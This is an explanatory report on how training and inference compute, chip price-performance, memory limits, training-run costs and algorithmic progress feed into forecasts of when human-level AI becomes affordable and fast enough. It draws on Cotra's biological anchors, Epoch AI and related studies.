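# Computing costs and the timing of human-level AI, from training runs to real-time robots and brain emulation

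## The basic quantities of computation, cost and speed

Human-level AI means, broadly, artificial intelligence that can do the work people do. Many forecasts of its arrival compare two amounts of computation: what it would take to train such a system, and what a developer can afford to buy. The best-known forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as a guide to the first amount and extrapolated prices and budgets to get the second. (TAI stands for "transformative AI", AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.)

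Developers also need other inputs, such as data and skilled staff. But computation is easy to count and has a long record of market prices, so forecasters often use it as a proxy for the rest.

### FLOP and FLOP per second

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A computation's total size is measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a chip performs it is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so a chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty days performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Thirty such chips reach the same total in one day.

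Writers often use "FLOPs" for both a total number of operations and a rate per second, which leads to mistakes. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^8 seconds, so the training run used about as much computation as a brain does in a little over three years, if the brain estimate is right. A reader who mistook the brain's rate for a total would wrongly conclude that GPT-3 used a hundred million times more computation than a brain.

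The thirty-day example uses a sustained rate, which in real training runs falls well short of the peak rate manufacturers advertise because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, puts typical use at 30–50% of peak for large training runs. It gives the example of an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The training run would have used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% of peak, or 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%.

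### Training and inference

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in tokens (short words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. Inference means using the trained model, which produces its answer one token at a time.

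The cost of both comes from simple counting. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token at inference. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N FLOP per training token, and over D tokens:

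**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived both rules in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the same count.

Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good example because three of its sizes were trained on the same amount of text, 36 trillion tokens. The training figures below are from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. The other two columns apply the 2N rule, at an arbitrary speed of 50 tokens per second.

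| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference per token (FLOP) | Inference at 50 tokens/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 4 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^11 |
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^11 |

The largest of the three took 4.7 times as much computation to train as the smallest, and it needs 4.7 times as much for every second it runs. Training computation tends to grow faster than this because developers also train larger models on more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needed roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. By the two rules, such a model takes about forty times as much computation to train and eight times as much to run.

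In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, the fraction used to process any one token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, and training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The rules are rough, partly because they omit attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones and requires more computation as the text gets longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for three Llama 2 models, which is 12–20% above the 6ND figure. An error of that size hardly matters for forecasts that span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

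Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate them, and the usual 6N for the update, for a total of about 10N per generated token.

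A larger uncertainty arises because companies often don't disclose N and D. Epoch AI then bases its estimates on hardware reports or test scores. It gives each entry in its database an error band. The best entries should be right to within a factor of three, while the weakest, including GPT-4, have a band of about a factor of 31 in either direction.

### When a training run becomes affordable

Computation can be priced by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used several methods to estimate what past models had cost, the simplest of which multiplies chip-hours by the rental price. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's widely used H100, and a developer gets 40% of that peak and pays $2 an hour. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. At that price, the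 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 run would take 1.2 million chip-hours and cost about $2.4 million. Counting experiments and failed attempts, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole development project takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run.

The basic calculation behind the forecasts is short. A developer can afford to train human-level AI once

**spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ requirement**

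Multiplying the first two factors gives the FLOP that the developer can buy. The third factor accounts for researchers' continuing discovery of ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters state the requirement in terms of a base year's methods and credit later developers with the improvement since then. Effective compute is the purchased FLOP multiplied by that improvement.

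Take some invented round numbers. A budget of $1 billion at the price above buys 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods have improved tenfold since the base year, that is 7 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. If the requirement were 10^30 FLOP, the developer would be short by a factor of about 140. How long that takes to close depends on growth. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay looking back at Cotra's forecast, has real computation growing 3.6 times a year and algorithms improving 3.0 times a year, or 10.7 times together before rounding. At that pace the gap closes in about two years. Without the algorithmic part it takes nearly four. (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has a higher current figure for training compute alone, 5 times a year.)

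Because the factors multiply, errors in some of them shift the predicted date of human-level AI more than errors in others. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only a year, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year until then.

The computation required for human-level AI is still the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody has trained such a system and recorded how much it used. Forecasters therefore look to the brain, the only working example of human-level intelligence.

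### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron gathers signals from other neurons, and when their combined effect passes a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike runs along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Synapses differ in strength, and these strengths change as an animal learns. Cotra works with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which gives between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals per second for the whole brain. The number of FLOP to count for each signal is a matter of judgement. Cotra also treats a model's parameters as broadly analogous to synapses, since both set the strength of a connection and can be adjusted. The analogy is loose, but much of the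 forecasting literature relies on it.

### Acting in time

A developer that meets the requirement can train the system, but whether the trained system can act in time depends on FLOP/s and delay.

A training run with half the chips takes twice as long but produces the same model. Other tasks can't be slowed down this way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a self-driving car, which must identify a hazard such as a pedestrian quickly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another common name for human-level AI.) The paper contrasts this with fixing a coding bug, where taking six hours instead of one minute makes a system less useful but not useless. Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and nearer 100 for fighter pilots and competitive gamers. Cotra reasons that if each pass through a model produces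 one action, matching people requires 4 to 10 passes per second.

More FLOP/s does not always buy a faster answer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the fact that a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. The time per token is then whichever is longer, the reading or the arithmetic:

**time per token = max( bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed, 2N × requests served together ÷ FLOP/s )**

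An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 billion bytes, which a chip that reads 3.2 trillion bytes a second can read in 5 milliseconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the arithmetic for one request takes only 16 microseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. An operator can use that time to serve about 300 requests at once, which makes each token about 300 times cheaper, but every user still waits 5 milliseconds for each token. Splitting the model across several chips shortens the wait, but the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, this overhead outweighs the gain and adding more makes the answer slower.

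Larger models are therefore slower as well as more expensive to run. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips that Erdil cites ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about 400 tokens per second, for 20 cents per million tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version ran at about 150 tokens per second and cost 90 cents per million.

### What counts as human-level

The effect of computation, cost and speed on the forecast date depends on how the forecaster defines human-level AI, especially on whether the definition includes physical work.

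*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately excludes motor skills and touch. It still includes speed, including reaction time, as one of its ten areas of ability. Burnell and colleagues also have ten areas, but they include motor movements among the outputs a system might produce, and they would measure speed separately.

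Other definitions cover everything people do for a living. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several, including the automation of most paid tasks and a test in which a machine enters an average American home, finds the ingredients and makes a cup of coffee. Most adults could easily pass this test, but an AI would need a robot body to do so.

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a survey words the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The two definitions are nearly identical, and both include physical work. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports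 that in the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2116, about 70 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents to the occupation question first had to consider specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think more about physical work. The survey a year earlier had given a date for full automation 48 years later than 2116, so neither date deserves much weight as a forecast.

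The economic model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) divides all work into cognitive and physical tasks and assigns each task the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human labour. This amount settles at a finite level for cognitive tasks. It is far higher for physical tasks, and infinite for a few, to represent hard limits such as a robot's need to respond in real time. The infinite amount is an assumption, not a measurement. But if it held for even one essential task, no training budget would deliver human-level AI in the broad sense, while the narrow, cognitive kind could still arrive on the schedule implied by the affordability calculation.

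## Cheaper chips and more expensive training runs

A dollar buys more computation each year, but the largest training runs cost more each year because developers enlarge them faster than chips get cheaper. In the November 2026 update of its trends dashboard, Epoch AI reports that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The cost of frontier training runs, meaning the largest of their time, grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the compute they use grows by a factor of 5.

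### Measuring price-performance

Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. The simplest measure divides a chip's speed by its launch price, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does. But that gives a chip that sold a million units the same weight as one that hardly sold at all. Epoch AI weights chips by sales instead. For each quarter it adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them:

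**price-performance = Σ (performance per chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price per chip × units sold)**

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits gives it the same score at both sizes.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, after inflation. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Until mid-2024, when most spending went to Nvidia's H100, price-performance rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Per dollar, the Blackwell chip GB200 offers 1.76 times the performance of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and the later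 GB300 offers 2.33 times.

One change of generation is thin evidence for an annual rate, and the sales data stop at the end of 2025. Longer records mostly show slower growth. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* summarises an Epoch survey of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, in which price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, or grew by a factor of 1.39 a year. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.35 a year in a separate analysis of how long training runs last. Over a decade, 1.35 compounds to a 20-fold gain and 1.49 to a 54-fold one. There is some longer-run support for the faster rate. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which works out at a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years, though this compares only two chips.

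A developer's figure also depends on whose chips it uses. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Part of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which buyers of its chips pay, whereas Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

### Rents and memory prices went up

Rent on older chips rose after Blackwell arrived, though most observers had expected it to fall. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers of computing capacity, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By August it was close to $3, according to figures from another tracker, Silicon Data, in 聯合新聞網's Taiwanese news report *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 list price from $3.85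 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The trackers all show a rise, but they differ on its size. For the B200, a Blackwell chip, Silicon Data reports an increase of roughly 15% between January and August. Figures from Ornn Data, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show an increase of 120% since January. Differences in contract type and date may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

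A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% of peak, performs 8.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar when it rents for $1.70 an hour, 6.1 × 10^17 at $2.35 and 4.8 × 10^17 at $3. For a developer renting H100s, the price of computation rose by about 75% in under a year. Blackwell chips still do more computation per dollar of purchase price than H100s, but a shortage can raise the price of computation by more than several quarters of engineering gains lower it.

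Memory prices rose even faster. AI servers use two kinds of DRAM, the standard type of working memory: ordinary modules and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the AI chip. The two compete for the same factory capacity (Evertiq, *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices*, 2025), so strong demand for one tightens the supply of the other. The market researcher TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast another 90–95% rise for the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026).

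Increases of about 80% and 40% followed in the next two quarters, according to TrendForce figures in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. TrendForce's latest forecast is for a rise of 10–15% in the final quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. If both forecasts held, prices rose about eightfold in fifteen months. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them, and that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations. That kept capacity off the market and pushed rents up further.

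### Why memory lags behind arithmetic

Chips have improved unevenly. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared about twenty years of changes in how fast server hardware calculates, reads from memory, and moves data between chips.

| Speed | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Links between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

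Part of the explanation is geometry. As transistors shrink, designers can fit more arithmetic circuits across the whole area of a chip, but data from outside has to come in over a limited number of connections, and sending a bit farther takes more energy. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) points out that DRAM's access time and bandwidth also depend on its size, so designers cannot freely make a memory both large and fast. Links between chips cover still longer distances, through cables and switches.

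Designers also chose to favour arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues note that makers of AI chips often leave out layers of cache, the small, fast memory close to the circuits, to make room for more calculation. Shorter number formats widened the gap too. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers allowed arithmetic to become more than ten times faster but only halved the memory each number takes up.

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee showed why this imbalance matters. Suppose a processor does one operation per clock cycle and finds 80% of its data in cache. One operation in five then needs a fetch from DRAM. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, DRAM limits the overall speed, and faster arithmetic doesn't increase it.

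A useful measure for AI models is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it loads. The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier performs about one FLOP per byte for a single request, but keeping its chip busy takes about 300. If arithmetic speed keeps growing by a factor of 3.0 every two years and memory speed by a factor of 1.6, the intensity needed to keep a chip busy will nearly double every two years.

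Gholami and colleagues saw the effect when they ran two small language models on the same Intel processor. GPT-2 took much longer than BERT-Base, although the two need about the same total FLOP. BERT-Base processes a whole text in one pass, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time and reloads its parameters for each.

Slow memory limits training less than inference, because training processes many tokens in parallel and reuses each parameter it loads. Training depends more on the links between chips, since a large run has to keep many thousands of chips in sync. According to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), the delay, bandwidth and coordination of these links become the dominant factors once a model is spread over many chips. Developers can sometimes use spare computing capacity to save memory. One method discards most of the intermediate results of a training step and recalculates them when needed,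 which cuts the memory they take up by up to a factor of five for about 20% more computation.

Manufacturers have recently put more effort into memory and the links between chips. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* uses an index of inference performance that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. On this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. One year of such growth does not close a gap that has widened for two decades, but the long-run rates may now overstate how quickly it is widening.

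### The cost of a training run

Chips are still useful after a training run ends, so the run should carry only part of their price. Cottier and colleagues charge it with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, a method called amortisation. They assume that value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which new chips had been improving, so hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year. Their formula is:

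**hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the annual rate of loss is 0.14 × ln 10, or 0.32. The value per chip includes its share of the rest of the server, which multiplies the chip's price by about 1.64, and of the network between servers, which multiplies it by another 1.23.

With its supporting equipment, a $30,000 chip therefore costs about $60,000. Together they lose about $19,500 in value a year, or $2.20 an hour. Using 10,000 of these chips for 90 days would add $48 million to the cost of a model, but the developer would first have to spend $600 million on the cluster. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million, including energy, compared with $800 million to buy the hardware.

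Energy cost is chip-hours times the power drawn per chip, including cooling and other overheads, times the price of electricity. On average, the chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated them for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B) by counting the contributors listed in each paper. For three of the models, they assumed that each contributor spent a median of 20% of working time on the project, within a range of 5% to 80%. For Gemini Ultra, which listed 941 contributors, they set a different share for each type of contributor. They put median pay at about $330,000 a year. Across development, including experiments, staff made up 29–49% of the cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff share is the weakest part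 of the cost estimate because the range for working time is so wide. A February 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses.

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of training grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. When the researchers excluded models trained on Google's chips, whose prices they had to estimate, the factor was 3.0. If the main trend continued from GPT-4, a training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

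The amortisation rule, which assumes that a chip loses more than a quarter of its value in a year, fitted the market badly in 2026. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. For a developer that owns its chips, the real cost of a run includes the rent it could have charged someone else, and that rent rose.

### Why the bill keeps growing

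The models in Epoch AI's cost series show both trends. Costs are in 2023 dollars, and the last column shows compute divided by cost.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (translation) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | $200,000 | 3 × 10^16 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5 × 10^17 |
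| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1 × 10^18 |

In the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the amount of computation a dollar buys grew about sixfold. Training compute grew 1,600-fold, so the cost of a training run rose 250-fold, or by a factor of 2.9 a year. That is between the 2.4 reported by Cottier and colleagues and the 3.5 on Epoch's dashboard. The rates differ partly because they cover different models and years. Cottier and colleagues include image and game-playing systems going back to 2016, while the dashboard's 3.5 appears beside figures for frontier language models since 2020.

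The growth rates on the dashboard fit together by multiplication:

**1.49 (computation per dollar) × 3.5 (spending) ≈ 5.2 (training compute)**

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the growth in training compute. The product of the growth rates for spending and price-performance is close to 5 partly by luck, because the price-performance rate of 1.49 covers only 2023 to 2025. The longer-run rate of 1.35 gives a product of 4.7, which is also within the interval. With either rate, spending accounts for at least three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in training compute takes less than three years at 5 times a year, but with flat budgets it would take more than eleven, at 1.49 times a year.

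Developers have been willing to pay for larger training runs because they have reliably produced better models. But each further step in performance multiplies the computation required, so a developer that wants steady improvement has to keep multiplying its budget, except for what it saves through cheaper chips and better algorithms.

### Longer runs, shorter numbers and busier chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 1.4-fold increase in run length accounts for closer to a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

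Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a run begins T years before a fixed end date. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and price-performance by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of 4.05. The run's effective compute is then proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T, which is largest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (about 8.6 months).

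On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. For a limit of one year instead, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs will reach it around 2029. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

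Epoch's price-performance figure multiplies by the number of bits, so by design it excludes the gain from shorter number formats. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get up to twice the operations from the same chip. Each halving can be done only once, and few bits are left to remove. Gholami and colleagues say it is difficult to train much below 16 bits without losing accuracy, although methods that mix 8-bit and 16-bit numbers look promising.

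The gains from using chips more fully are also limited. Raising utilisation from 30% to 50% of peak performance increases a cluster's output by two thirds, but utilisation cannot exceed 100%. High utilisation is also harder to maintain in larger clusters, because more chips wait for data to arrive over the links. Lower-precision numbers and higher utilisation therefore cannot keep multiplying output by the same factor each year for long.

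### Larger models or more data

A developer can use extra computation for more parameters, more training text, or both. Between 2018 and 2022, most of the extra computation went into parameters. Gholami and colleagues found that the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years while training compute grew 750-fold. On a logarithmic scale, model size accounted for about 90% of the increase in compute.

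The balance has since shifted toward data. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), datasets for language models double every eight months and training compute doubles every five, which is growth of 2.8 and 5.3 times a year. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, this implies that parameters grow about 1.9 times a year and that data now accounts for more than 60% of the increase in compute. The split is approximate because the two series cover somewhat different sets of models.

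Inference costs are one reason to prefer more training data over more parameters. Each extra parameter raises the cost of every token the model produces, whereas a company pays for extra training text only once. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more text.

### The largest known run

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, was still the largest training run on public record in late 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation plus power, and got about $490 million both times. These estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI. If the FLOP and chip-hour figures are both right, the chips ran at about 56% of their 16-bit peak, which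 is a little above the usual range, so one of the two figures may be somewhat off.

At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the record should have reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has enough hardware for such a run. It has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and at 40% of peak it could perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But about 325,000 of the site's Nvidia chips are committed to Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk said in April that SpaceXAI was training seven models there, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Grok 5, which he had planned for early 2026, had not appeared by early December.

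Other companies may have done larger runs without publishing enough to estimate their size, but there is evidence that some chose smaller ones. *Power & grid demand*, a website that displays Epoch's data, lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite Grok 4's record amount of training data. Developers were putting much of their computation into experiments to find out which training methods work before committing to a very large run. Their total use of computation was therefore growing faster than the size of the largest run.

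### Limits on further growth

Spending on computing was still rising steeply in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the cost of the largest training run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would pass $20 billion in mid-2028. Even if that run lasted nine months and used up 24% of its hardware's value, the cluster would cost roughly $80 billion.

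Companies increasingly borrow to build at this scale. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX secured $40 billion in debt for chips and data centers in 2026, and that shares in AI companies fell the same month on doubts about whether heavily indebted data-center operators could earn enough. A developer can probably finance a buildout a few times larger if its revenue keeps up, but it is much less clear that lenders would keep supplying 3.5 times as much every year.

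A data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, so a developer planning a run for the end of 2028 needs to start on a new site now. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued from Colossus 2, the largest site would have about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by then. Developers can join several sites for one run, but the links between sites are slower than those inside a single building.

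The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Memory is one constraint on supply. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers of high-bandwidth memory instead of 12 on its Rubin Ultra chip. That would give each chip a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM could equip 50% more chips.

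Training compute has grown twice as fast as this supply. That is possible only while the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. If the largest run now uses 1% of all AI chips, and its compute grows 5 times a year while the supply grows 2.5 times, its share will double every year and exceed 100% within seven years. Longer runs would delay this, but their length is also limited.

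Growth has to slow well before then, because developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and they compete with each other for new deliveries. The world still has far more chips than one training run needs. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total stock in January 2026, which could have supplied Grok 4's chip-hours in about 16 hours. But once a developer can't increase its share of the chips or usefully make its runs any longer, its training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. At 2.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years instead of three, which pushes back the dates in any forecast that assumes the current pace.

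## Getting the same ability from less computation

Developers find ways to train a model of the same quality with fewer FLOP, such as new network designs, cleaner training text, better rules for adjusting the parameters, and a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress. By most estimates, it cuts the computation needed to train language models by a factor of about 3 a year, while the price-performance of chips improves by a factor of 1.49. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed much slower algorithmic progress, which is one reason its dates now look too late.

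### Measuring against a fixed target

The standard way to measure this progress is to pick a level of performance and track how many FLOP the best method of each year needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the dominant approach to recognising images. By 2019, a newer network could reach the same accuracy with 1/44 of the computation. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

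Few developers retrain a new language model just to match an old one's score, so the rate of progress for language models has to be estimated statistically. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula relating a model's error at predicting text to its size, training data and year, and used the effect of the year as their measure of algorithmic progress. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

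Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work, the task time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Whitfill and colleagues examined two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods and differ mainly in training compute.

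Suppose that ten times the compute, with the same methods, triples the time horizon. Horizons have grown about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute has grown at nearly the same rate. Compute alone would then have lengthened horizons by a factor of 1.8 a year, and better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 1.9. Achieving that 1.9 with compute alone would take 3.7 times as much of it, so algorithms would have improved 3.7-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues give a figure of about 3.5. A single slope fitted their 30 data points well, but the data came from only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

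*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares the result from Ho and colleagues with two others, a factor of about 4 a year suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a factor of about 3 a year estimated from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured errors in predicting text, the price estimate concerns the cost of answering test questions, and Amodei's number is one insider's guess.

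### The rate depends on the task

Hernandez and Brown also found that the computation needed to match a 2014 machine translation system fell 61-fold in three years. The yearly factor was more than twice the one they found for images.

A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold speedup made in 82 steps. Part of this gain would not show up in a count of FLOP, because the contest measures time, and a program can finish sooner by keeping the chips busier without performing fewer operations.

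| Fixed target | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Quality of a 2014 translation system | 2014–2017 | 61× | 3.9× |
| Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | – | 2.8× |
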